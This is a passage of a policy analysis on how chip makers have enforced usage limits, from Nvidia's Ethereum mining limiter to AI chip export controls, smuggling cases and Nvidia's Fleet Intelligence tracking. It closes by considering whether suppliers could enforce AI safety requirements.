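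### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Until 2022, Ethereum paid people to maintain its ledger through mining, in which computers raced to find a code that the network would accept and the winner earned new coins. A graphics card's mining speed, or hash rate, is the number of guesses it makes per second. Graphics cards were good at mining, so miners bought cards that gamers wanted during a worldwide chip shortage. The hardware news site TechPowerUp reported that miners and scalpers (people who resell at a markup) got roughly 25% of current cards in early 2021, about 700,000.

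On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for its new $329 card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia would also sell miners a separate line of chips, called CMP, that could not produce graphics.

Nvidia said it throttled Ethereum mining on its GeForce cards to get them to gamers, but it also had commercial reasons. Its CMP mining chips sold for higher prices and did not compete with its gaming cards. Miners who never bought gaming cards also couldn't flood the second-hand market with them after a crash, as miners had in 2018, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

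Mining was easy to detect because it reads memory at random and almost constantly, which games and most other programs don't do. Smith had not seen the limit slow down anything else. The limit was harder to enforce. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) immediately warned that miners could remove the limit from every RTX 3060 by defeating a single driver. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told journalists that the limit was "not just a driver thing" because it depended on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

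Nvidia's anti-mining limit on the GeForce RTX 3060 failed within three weeks of the card's release because of the company's own mistake. In March 2021, Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code, as Smith (2021) recounts in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew it but couldn't stop people from passing on copies. A card mining at full speed made about $5 a day in profit, enough to recover its purchase price in 66 days. The damage was partial because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

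In May 2021 Nvidia made a second attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. It extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate", and gave them firmware that rejected older drivers. The limit did not apply to cards that people already owned, as Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, or to Nvidia's $1,500 flagship, which was less popular with miners. Pirzada reports in *Rare NVIDIA Non-LHR RTX 3080 Cards* that cards without the limit then rose in value.

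The second version of the limit was fully effective for about three months. On 15 August 2021 the mining program NBMiner raised the speed of the limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal. TechPowerUp (2021) called it the first public program to do so, though private groups had already claimed similar results. Some miners used the idle part of the card to mine a second currency. In early 2022 a group that had stolen data from Nvidia offered a complete bypass for $1 million, but Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022), doubted that even a large miner would recover the money before Ethereum stopped using graphics cards.

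On 7 May 2022, the software company NiceHash announced a program that fully removed Nvidia's limit on crypto mining speed, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the program raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million to about 108 million guesses a second. By 19 May, NiceHash had also restored 90% of the speed of two models with a newer version of the limit, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported.

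Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. Nvidia removed its limit on mining speed the next month without mentioning it in the driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). A miner who bought a limited card in late May 2021 and always ran the best public software would have averaged about 75% of full speed until mining ended, compared with the 50% Nvidia had advertised.

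### AMD's refusal, prices and supply

AMD declined to copy the limit. "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter," a product manager said in March 2021, according to The Block's *AMD says it won't try and stop crypto miners* (2021). AMD argued that its cards were less suited to mining anyway. PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining* questioned whether AMD could have imposed a serious block, since its Linux drivers are open source and anyone can change them.

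AMD refused to limit mining on its cards, so miners who couldn't get an older, unrestricted Nvidia card could buy AMD's instead. An unrestricted Nvidia RTX 3080 made about 98 million guesses a second, and Nvidia's limit halved that to about 49 million. AMD's high-end cards made 58 to 64 million.

Over 80% of the current gaming chips that Nvidia shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021 had the mining limit, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards, although TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it to suggest that most had reached gamers. Miners could still make money with limited cards, which mined at half speed and, from mid-August, could reach 70% of full speed.

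Resale prices also remained high just after Nvidia extended the limit. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, studied daily resale prices of four Nvidia models between June and September 2021. The cards sold for between 154% and 257% of list price. The RTX 3080, listed at $699, averaged $1,661. A 1% rise in the price of Ethereum was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in the prices of the two models that offered miners the most speed per dollar. Prices of the other two showed no clear link to Ethereum's.

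The link is statistically solid but weak, since Ethereum's price explained only about 8% of the daily variation even for the RTX 3080. Wilson's data also don't separate limited cards from unlimited ones, so the study can't directly show the limit's effect.

TechSpot (2021) partly credited Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining for a 6% fall in the resale price of the RTX 3060 Ti that August. But the price of the RTX 3070, which also came in versions with the limit, rose more that month than that of any other current Nvidia card. By early 2022, some models still sold for twice their list price.

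Prices fell after that as mining became less profitable. In the two weeks before Ethereum ended mining, the RTX 3080 sold for an average of $609 on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. Some of the drop is because Wilson's cards were unused and many of the eBay cards were not. Even so, the timing fits the end of the mining boom far better than it fits the limit, because prices were among their highest in the months when the limit was strongest. Prices might have been even higher without the limit, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

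The mining limit does not seem to have cost Nvidia anything. Gaming revenue reached a record $3.06 billion in the August quarter, up 85% from a year earlier. The plan to move miners to CMP chips was less successful, bringing in $266 million instead of the $400 million Nvidia had forecast.

### The ban on consumer cards in data centres

Nvidia had earlier tried to limit the use of its gaming cards by contract. Around New Year 2018, it added a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment" to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers (The Register, *Nvidia: Using cheap GeForce, Titan GPUs in servers?*, 2018). The only exception was blockchain processing, which includes mining. The licence text published by Nvidia covers the software and expressly excludes the sale of the hardware. But a card can't work properly without the driver, so in practice the clause restricts the card too.

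A gaming card cost $699 at the time, and Nvidia's leading data-centre card cost more than $9,000. The data-centre card was far faster, especially at high-precision arithmetic, but a technician at a medical research facility told The Register that much of the facility's work didn't need that precision. Nvidia said it had never designed gaming cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of a server room. That is hard to accept as the whole reason, because the clause made an exception for blockchain, and mining farms also run cards day and night. Protecting the price of the data-centre cards explains the clause better.

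Little is known about how Nvidia enforces its clause restricting the use of GeForce cards in data centres. Nvidia said it would talk to each user who broke the clause "on a case-by-case basis" and did not intend to stop non-commercial research. It also acknowledged that there are many types of data centre, which leaves the boundary vague. No lawsuit over the clause seems to have become public. The largest cloud companies mainly rent out data-centre chips, as Nvidia wants, while smaller rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai have openly offered GeForce cards. Large cloud companies have more reason to obey because they depend on Nvidia for future deliveries and can't hide what they rent out.

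Nvidia has kept the clause and made it stricter. The licence in Nvidia (2025) drops the blockchain exception, and a separate term forbids users to bypass technical limits in the software. A user who breaks the licence loses it automatically and must destroy all copies. The driver keeps working after termination, so the penalty matters only to users who fear a lawsuit or displeasing a supplier.

### Copiers, drones, satellite terminals and other machines

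Central banks persuaded the makers of copiers and image software to limit copying of money. Colour copiers recognise a pattern of small rings on many banknotes and refuse to copy them. In 2003 Adobe added a different detector to Photoshop, supplied by a group of central banks that kept its workings secret. Adobe acknowledged the detector only after customers found they could not open pictures of banknotes.

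Both counterfeit detectors work offline and send no reports. They stop casual copying of banknotes, but a counterfeiter can use another program or older equipment. According to the Secret Service, digital printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 1995 and nearly 60% by 2013. Printers improved greatly over those years, so the detectors may still have prevented a good deal of counterfeiting.

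DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, programmed them not to take off in restricted areas such as airports. After one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, DJI released an update that blocked flights over central Washington, though no American law required it to. The drones compared their satellite position with a stored map, so they needed a connection only for updates and for permission to enter some zones. Some owners modified their drones to bypass the blocks, but most had little to gain from doing so.

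In January 2025, after about a decade of automatic flight blocks, DJI chose to replace most of them in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that the law makes the pilot responsible. The timing looked bad because a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles only days before. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, said there was substantial evidence that the blocks had made flying safer.

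SpaceX tightly controls its Starlink terminals, which are useless without its satellites. It can refuse service to a whole area or to a single terminal. In September 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he feared escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine that month, which SpaceX disputed. These were highly consequential limits, and no court or legislature had authorised them.

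Limits by area could not block Russian troops at the front without also blocking Ukrainian ones, and Russian units were using Starlink terminals that had reached them through other countries. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began to allow only registered terminals, which Ukrainian officials said cut off many Russian units. Combining a customer list with SpaceX's ability to withdraw service worked much better than limiting service by location alone.

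The farm machines are a simpler case, because the lock protected the owner. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines, worth about $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported that some turned up in Chechnya, over 1,000 km away, where the thieves couldn't start them because they had been locked remotely. The thieves were looking for ways around the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts. The lock command had to reach each machine over a mobile network. Farmers resent Deere's control over the same software when they want to repair their own tractors, and the FTC sued the company over its repair restrictions in January 2025.

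Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's extreme ultraviolet chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this remotely. A working machine would be worth billions of dollars to an invader, though it would need regular servicing and spare parts from ASML. Nobody has used the shut-off, so the only evidence that it works is what the companies told officials.

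| Limit | Who wanted it | Effect on the maker | Connection needed? | What a bypass was worth | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining | Nvidia | Protected future card sales | No | Up to about $6 a day per card in 2021 | Three months at full strength |
| Cards in data centres | Nvidia | Protected a price gap of over $8,000 | No | Much of that gap, for some jobs | Mostly for large clouds, poorly for small ones |
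| Copying banknotes | Central banks | Small cost | No | Little, given other methods | Against casual copying |
| Drone flight zones | DJI, to satisfy regulators | Goodwill, some annoyed customers | For updates and permissions | Little for most pilots | Mostly, until DJI dropped it |
| Starlink coverage | SpaceX, later Ukraine | Less risk of being drawn into the war | Always | Military advantage | Yes, once terminals were registered |
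| Stolen farm machines | The dealer | Little cost | To receive the lock | Up to about $300,000 per harvester | At first; later fate unclear |
| Chip-making machines | Governments | Reassured its regulators | Probably | Billions of dollars | Never used |

### What a limit on AI computation would share with these cases

The money at stake in bypassing a limit on AI chips would be closer to that for chip-making machines than for mining cards. Undoing the mining limit earned the owner of an RTX 3080 about $6 a day at 2021 prices, before electricity. An H100 rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so a limit that halved its speed would cost the owner about $24 to $36 a day. A bypass for 10,000 H100s would therefore be worth at least $240,000 a day. At the thieves' asking price of $1 million, which looked absurd to miners, it would pay for itself in three or four days.

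AI companies would be quite different customers from cryptocurrency miners, though. About 20 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum by the time mining ended, according to Tom's Hardware. Their owners had little to fear from installing a free program to bypass the limit, because Nvidia had no practical way to find or punish them. A company with 10,000 H100s is easy to find, and it could lose its next delivery if one engineer reported a bypass. The mining case is a much better guide to how smugglers would behave than to how these companies would.

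Training runs would also be harder to detect than mining was. Ethereum mining used the card in one fixed and unusual way, whereas a developer can disguise a training run as other work. Banknotes were even easier to detect because central banks put a mark on them, but dangerous training runs carry no such mark. A certificate could mark tested models instead, but a chip would then have to block everything without one, including the work of every honest customer who had not applied.

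Nvidia would have less reason to support a safety limit on AI training than it had to support its mining limit. It wanted to keep miners away from gaming cards, yet it dropped the mining limit as soon as it had no use for it. DJI likewise stopped blocking flights when it decided that pilots should take responsibility. A limit on AI training would immediately reduce the value of Nvidia's most profitable products. AMD refused to block mining even though blocking it might have pleased its gaming customers, and it would have much more to gain from refusing to limit AI training. A law that bound both companies would remove that advantage and stop either from quietly dropping the limit in a driver update.

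The driver Nvidia released by accident shows a risk in any design that relies on signed software. That one genuine driver had no expiry date and removed the usage limit on cards already sold, and only new cards came with firmware that rejected old drivers. An AI chip could reject outdated software from the start, and an expiring licence would limit how long a mistake lasted, though owners would then depend on the supplier for renewals.

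Starlink's limits held up best because SpaceX sells a service and keeps the satellites, much as a cloud company keeps its chips. A chip in the customer's building is more like a graphics card, because the customer can try again after each failed bypass, while the supplier has to get the design right before delivery.

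## How AI chip suppliers have enforced export rules since 2022

Since October 2022, American export rules have made Nvidia, AMD and TSMC responsible for keeping advanced chips from certain buyers, mostly in China. Nvidia was free to drop its mining limit because it had imposed the limit itself, but it must follow the export rules. The companies' record of enforcing them is the most direct evidence of how chip suppliers behave as gatekeepers, although none of the rules is a safety requirement.

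### What a supplier checks before a sale

The US government told Nvidia and AMD by letter in August 2022 that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China, and general rules followed in October. BIS, the agency that enforces these rules, defines the controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence to go to China.

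Nvidia legally designed products to fit under each limit. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS rewrote the rule a year later to cover them, and Nvidia then released the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. If a safety requirement applied only above some number of operations, suppliers and developers would probably stay just below that number.

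The supplier also has to check the buyer. It compares the buyer's name with the government's list of barred companies, finds out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and asks what the chips are for. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs, such as a data centre that won't confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips. Under export law, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so it can't protect itself by refusing to investigate.

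BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction without proving that the company knew of a violation. At a profit margin of 75%, the maximum fine is about 2.7 times the profit on the sale. A supplier that cared only about such fines would turn down a doubtful order if it thought its chance of paying the maximum was above 37.5%. That threshold is high given how few people BIS has to find violations. CNAS noted in 2025 that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The risk of criminal charges, or of Congress closing a market, probably matters more to a company of Nvidia's size.

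### What it sees afterwards

Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, so it learns little from a lawful first sale about who ends up with them. In the financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but under 2% of its sales were shipped there. Billing addresses are therefore a poor guide to where chips go, but the gap doesn't show that any were smuggled, because companies often pay through Singapore for machines that go elsewhere.

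After delivery, a supplier can learn more from repair requests and visits to customers. Nvidia checks some sites to confirm that its products are still there. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers they considered likely to reach China.

### How many chips got through

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate was preliminary and based on public evidence, and the wide range reflects how little of the trade is visible. At about $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion.

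In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China over three months. A server with eight B200 chips cost up to about $490,000 there, or $61,000 a chip, around 50% more than in the United States. At that price $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year if sales continued at that pace. That is less than half of CNAS's median estimate, but the newspaper could count only the deals it found.

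Both methods miss chips that Chinese companies used in other countries, and neither can distinguish a supplier's carelessness from a buyer's deception. The court cases show more clearly how the chips got past the checks.

| Case | Alleged method | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men lied to server makers about who would use the machines | Servers worth about $390 million |
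| California, August 2025 | Two people sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people used a property company that sold no property | 400 A100s; agents stopped two further shipments |
| Texas, December 2025 | A network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand | At least $160 million |
| New York, March 2026 | Three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, sold servers through a Southeast Asian company | About $2.5 billion in sales, with $510 million diverted in a few weeks |

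The owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty in the December case. The other entries are what prosecutors alleged when they brought charges.

In each case, a buyer with a plausible reason to want the chips obtained them before they were diverted. Better checks by Nvidia on its direct customers would have caught few of these schemes, because the lies came a step or two further down the supply chain. Inspectors doing spot checks can also be deceived. In the New York case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count and used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. Supermicro was not charged, but the alleged participants included a senior insider who would have understood the company's compliance checks.

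### Huawei-designed chips made by TSMC

The largest known enforcement failure happened at the foundry TSMC, which had stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, when American rules forbade it. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC had supplied matching chips to Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

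CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these pieces of silicon, called dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies and has about 80% of an H100's rated speed. Two million dies could make up to a million processors, equal in rated speed to about 800,000 H100s, although some would be lost in assembly. That is more than five times CNAS's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024.

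TSMC told the American government about the match and stopped supplying Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Two months later the department put Sophgo on its list of barred companies. TSMC also dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, as a customer after an internal review at TSMC found a possible link to Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but the government had not announced one by the end of that year.

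The more lasting consequence was a new rule for foundries in January 2025. A foundry can't easily tell who drew the design file it receives, so the rule presumes that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which can be counted without knowing the customer's intentions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS tightened the rule again in November 2026 by limiting how designers without approval can overcome the presumption.

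The TSMC case suggests that a foundry would act quickly if its government ordered it to enforce safety requirements, but would need a rule based on something it can measure. An outside laboratory found the violation years after TSMC had ended its open business with Huawei.

### How Chinese buyers and regulators responded

Besides buying smuggled chips and switching to Huawei's, Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on two cases in which no restricted chip entered China. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. In the other, about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips went through an American server company to an Indonesian telecoms company, which planned to rent them to a Shanghai start-up.

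China's regulators objected to tracking functions in American chips before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Over the next two months officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported that they had told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

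In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month, according to Reuters, Chinese authorities told customs officers that the H200 was not permitted. The authorities later approved some purchases.

China also wanted its companies to buy Huawei chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. The complaint still gave Nvidia a commercial reason to resist tracking, because a supplier known to report on its customers to one government will lose sales in other countries. A safety requirement might meet less resistance if several governments had agreed on it, although Chinese officials would have the same doubts about any check whose results American officials could see.

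### The remote-access rule

Companies had generally assumed that they could rent controlled chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended that assumption for large customers. It requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement covers chips anywhere in the world.

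"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 750 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take nearly 13 months to do 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union requires notice of a training run. The TPP threshold applies to one data centre, or to several linked to work as a single system. A Chinese company could therefore stay under it by renting from several unconnected data centres, which makes training one large model harder but not impossible. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

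The rule has several features that a safety requirement might share:

- It continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it may need a licence even though the original sale was lawful.
- It covers whoever transfers the chips, including people who had no part in the first sale.
- It has an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. An operator that relies on the exception has to know what kind of work its customer is doing.

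That exception is close to a usage condition, and in practice the cloud company will have to check whether it is met. Nvidia is responsible for what it knows when it sells the chips, but it can't tell from a chip's location whether the chip is running a recommendation system or a chatbot.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule makes some claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The rule requires a licence for sales to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts American companies there if the exporter reports the sale. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the changes would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia. Malaysia is considering its own law to oversee data centres and advanced chips.

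BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the response of a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Exporters will still have to ask BIS how to interpret the rule.

A draft that Reuters and Bloomberg described in March 2026 would have gone much further. It would have required permission to export advanced AI chips to nearly every country, with heavier conditions for larger installations. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have had to give security guarantees or invest in American AI. The draft never became a rule. In November BIS formally repealed most of the January 2025 caps on computing power, which it had never enforced.

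### From "no evidence" to an admission

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over diverted servers. Three months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", noting that a complete Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and couldn't be carried in a pocket. Smugglers in later cases used freight companies and false paperwork.

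In December 2025, Nvidia responded to a report that smugglers had built data centres to pass inspection and then dismantled them. It said this seemed "farfetched" and that it had seen nothing to substantiate it. The charges about dummy servers came three months later and concern a different scheme but a similar trick.

Also in March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible", although Nvidia had been offering customers an optional tracking tool for about three months. The tool supports Representative Foster's account that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

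The United States was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, for suspected smuggling.

On 1 December, House investigators questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China illegally (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules.

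Both statements could be true. A supplier's main legal duty is to act on what it knows or ought to suspect, and it can do that while chips are diverted through resellers it has never dealt with. Even if the investigations confirm that Nvidia met this duty, that would not show that suppliers can prevent diversion.

### Fleet Intelligence

The optional tool was an early version of Fleet Intelligence, which uses a program installed on a customer's servers to report on the chips in them. According to Martin, Nvidia advertised it in May 2026 as a way for customers to see where all their chips are, monitor the chips' health and verify their integrity cryptographically. Customers could also inspect the program's source code. Nvidia had added a compliance check to a product that data-centre operators had a reason to want anyway.

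Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in stages. By early November 2026 it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence before they could become Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, whether or not they want to be partners. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

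Combining software with visits would probably have made the dummy-server trick much harder. An inspector counting boxes can mistake a dummy for a server, but a dummy has no genuine chip to answer a cryptographic check. Smugglers could instead unplug the real chips and report a fault, so the checks would have to run often enough for inspectors to notice when chips stopped responding.

The tool still covers only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Its 100,000 or so chips would make up under 2% of the total at the end of 2025 even if all of them were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The requirement also leaves out the American hyperscalers. This makes sense for an anti-smuggling measure, since companies like Microsoft are unlikely to resell their chips to smugglers, but a safety requirement would need to cover them because the largest training runs take place on their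 machines.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. It might withhold partner status, delay deliveries or stop selling to the company. It is also unclear whether neoclouds must install the tool on chips they already own, and how long a chip can go without reporting before Nvidia treats it as missing. Nvidia runs the system itself, although CSET recommended that a certified third party run it.

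### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would settle some of these questions. The original bill gave exporters 180 days to fit location checks and required them to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This reporting duty would make suppliers whistleblowers as well as bouncers, in Kraakman's terms.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the Secretary could choose among several kinds, including location signals, company statements, and periodic on-site audits. Any one of these could be enough. The department would also have to use methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

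Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a cheater could prepare for them. Rehman admits having no legal experience, and the department could still order inspections at short notice. But the alleged warehouse of dummy servers is what one would expect if smugglers knew about inspections in advance.

By November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first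 time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and they expected to release the full text within days. Neither chamber had voted on it.

Of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act would probably cost Nvidia the most, because it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more power over chip exports in general. A location check would cost Nvidia much less, and the company may well have calculated that accepting tracking could help it avoid or soften limits on what it can sell.

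### What Nvidia promised the White House

Nvidia, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, is also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI safety commitments signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of all kinds. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

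As Reuters describes them, these commitments concern each company's own staff and controls. They do not require Nvidia to ask anything of its customers, and buying its chips creates no duty. The other five companies all use AI chips on a huge scale and made their promises directly to the White House, so Nvidia isn't needed to pass requirements on to them. The accord could have been a natural place to add a supplier's duty, such as not selling to developers that refuse an audit, since the biggest American chip designer and several of the leading developers took part.

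### Why Nvidia acted, and whether it would act for safety

Nvidia had the technology for a year before it required anyone outside its partner programme to use it. During that year, the politics changed much more than the engineering. Within four weeks in November 2026, Nvidia faced the scandal over its chief executive, a new rule restricting its customers in five countries, and bills threatening its remaining sales in China. It announced the neocloud requirement the day before the chief executive's first session with Congress.

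Customers also had a reason to accept the tool, because sellers thought it might help those customers win export licences. A neocloud in Malaysia that can prove where its chips are is easier for BIS to approve. Approval also lets Nvidia sell more chips in a region where buyers now need licences, so this is a rare case where checking customers may increase a supplier's revenue.

Nvidia also stood to gain from legislation. It now applies the remote-access rule worldwide and has asked Congress to give the rule a statutory basis. A company that must enforce a rule anyway would like its competitors to be bound by it too, and to avoid lawsuits from customers who think the rule exceeds the agency's powers.

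Very little of this applies to safety requirements, because no export licence depends on whether a developer has run its safety tests. The politics also differ. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren says that, whatever people think of AI regulation in general, she has not met an American who wants China's military to use American AI against the United States. Warren wants much stricter AI regulation herself, but she evidently thought the export argument could persuade people who don't.

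The neoclouds that must install Fleet Intelligence are mostly small and foreign, with little influence in Washington, whereas a testing requirement would fall mainly on the American developers and hyperscalers that account for much of Nvidia's business.

The government could give suppliers a similar motive by adding safety conditions to export licences. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might get its chips on condition that it reports large training runs. Nvidia would have the same reason to check compliance as it has now, because future sales to that data centre would depend on the licence. However, these conditions would cover only developers who use chips in countries where a licence is required. Companies training models in the United States, including most of the leading developers, buy or rent chips without one.

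## Legal and political analysis of a chip supplier as rule enforcer

Where export licences don't apply, a supplier that wanted to impose safety requirements would have to rely on its own patents, contracts, software licences and freedom to choose its customers.

Two hypothetical conditions help show how far these powers go. Under the *framework condition*, the supplier delivers no chips to a developer that hasn't published a safety framework, a document stating which dangers the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the *lapsing licence*, each chip slows down when its licence runs out, and the supplier renews the licence only for customers that follow its safety rules. The framework condition applies before the supplier delivers the chip, while the lapsing licence applies afterwards, to a machine the customer usually owns.

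### What a supplier controls after a sale

Patents give a supplier almost no control over chips it has sold. The leading American case involved Lexmark, which sold printer toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them only once, and put a microchip in each one to prevent refilling. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, got around the microchip, and sold them refilled. Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement.

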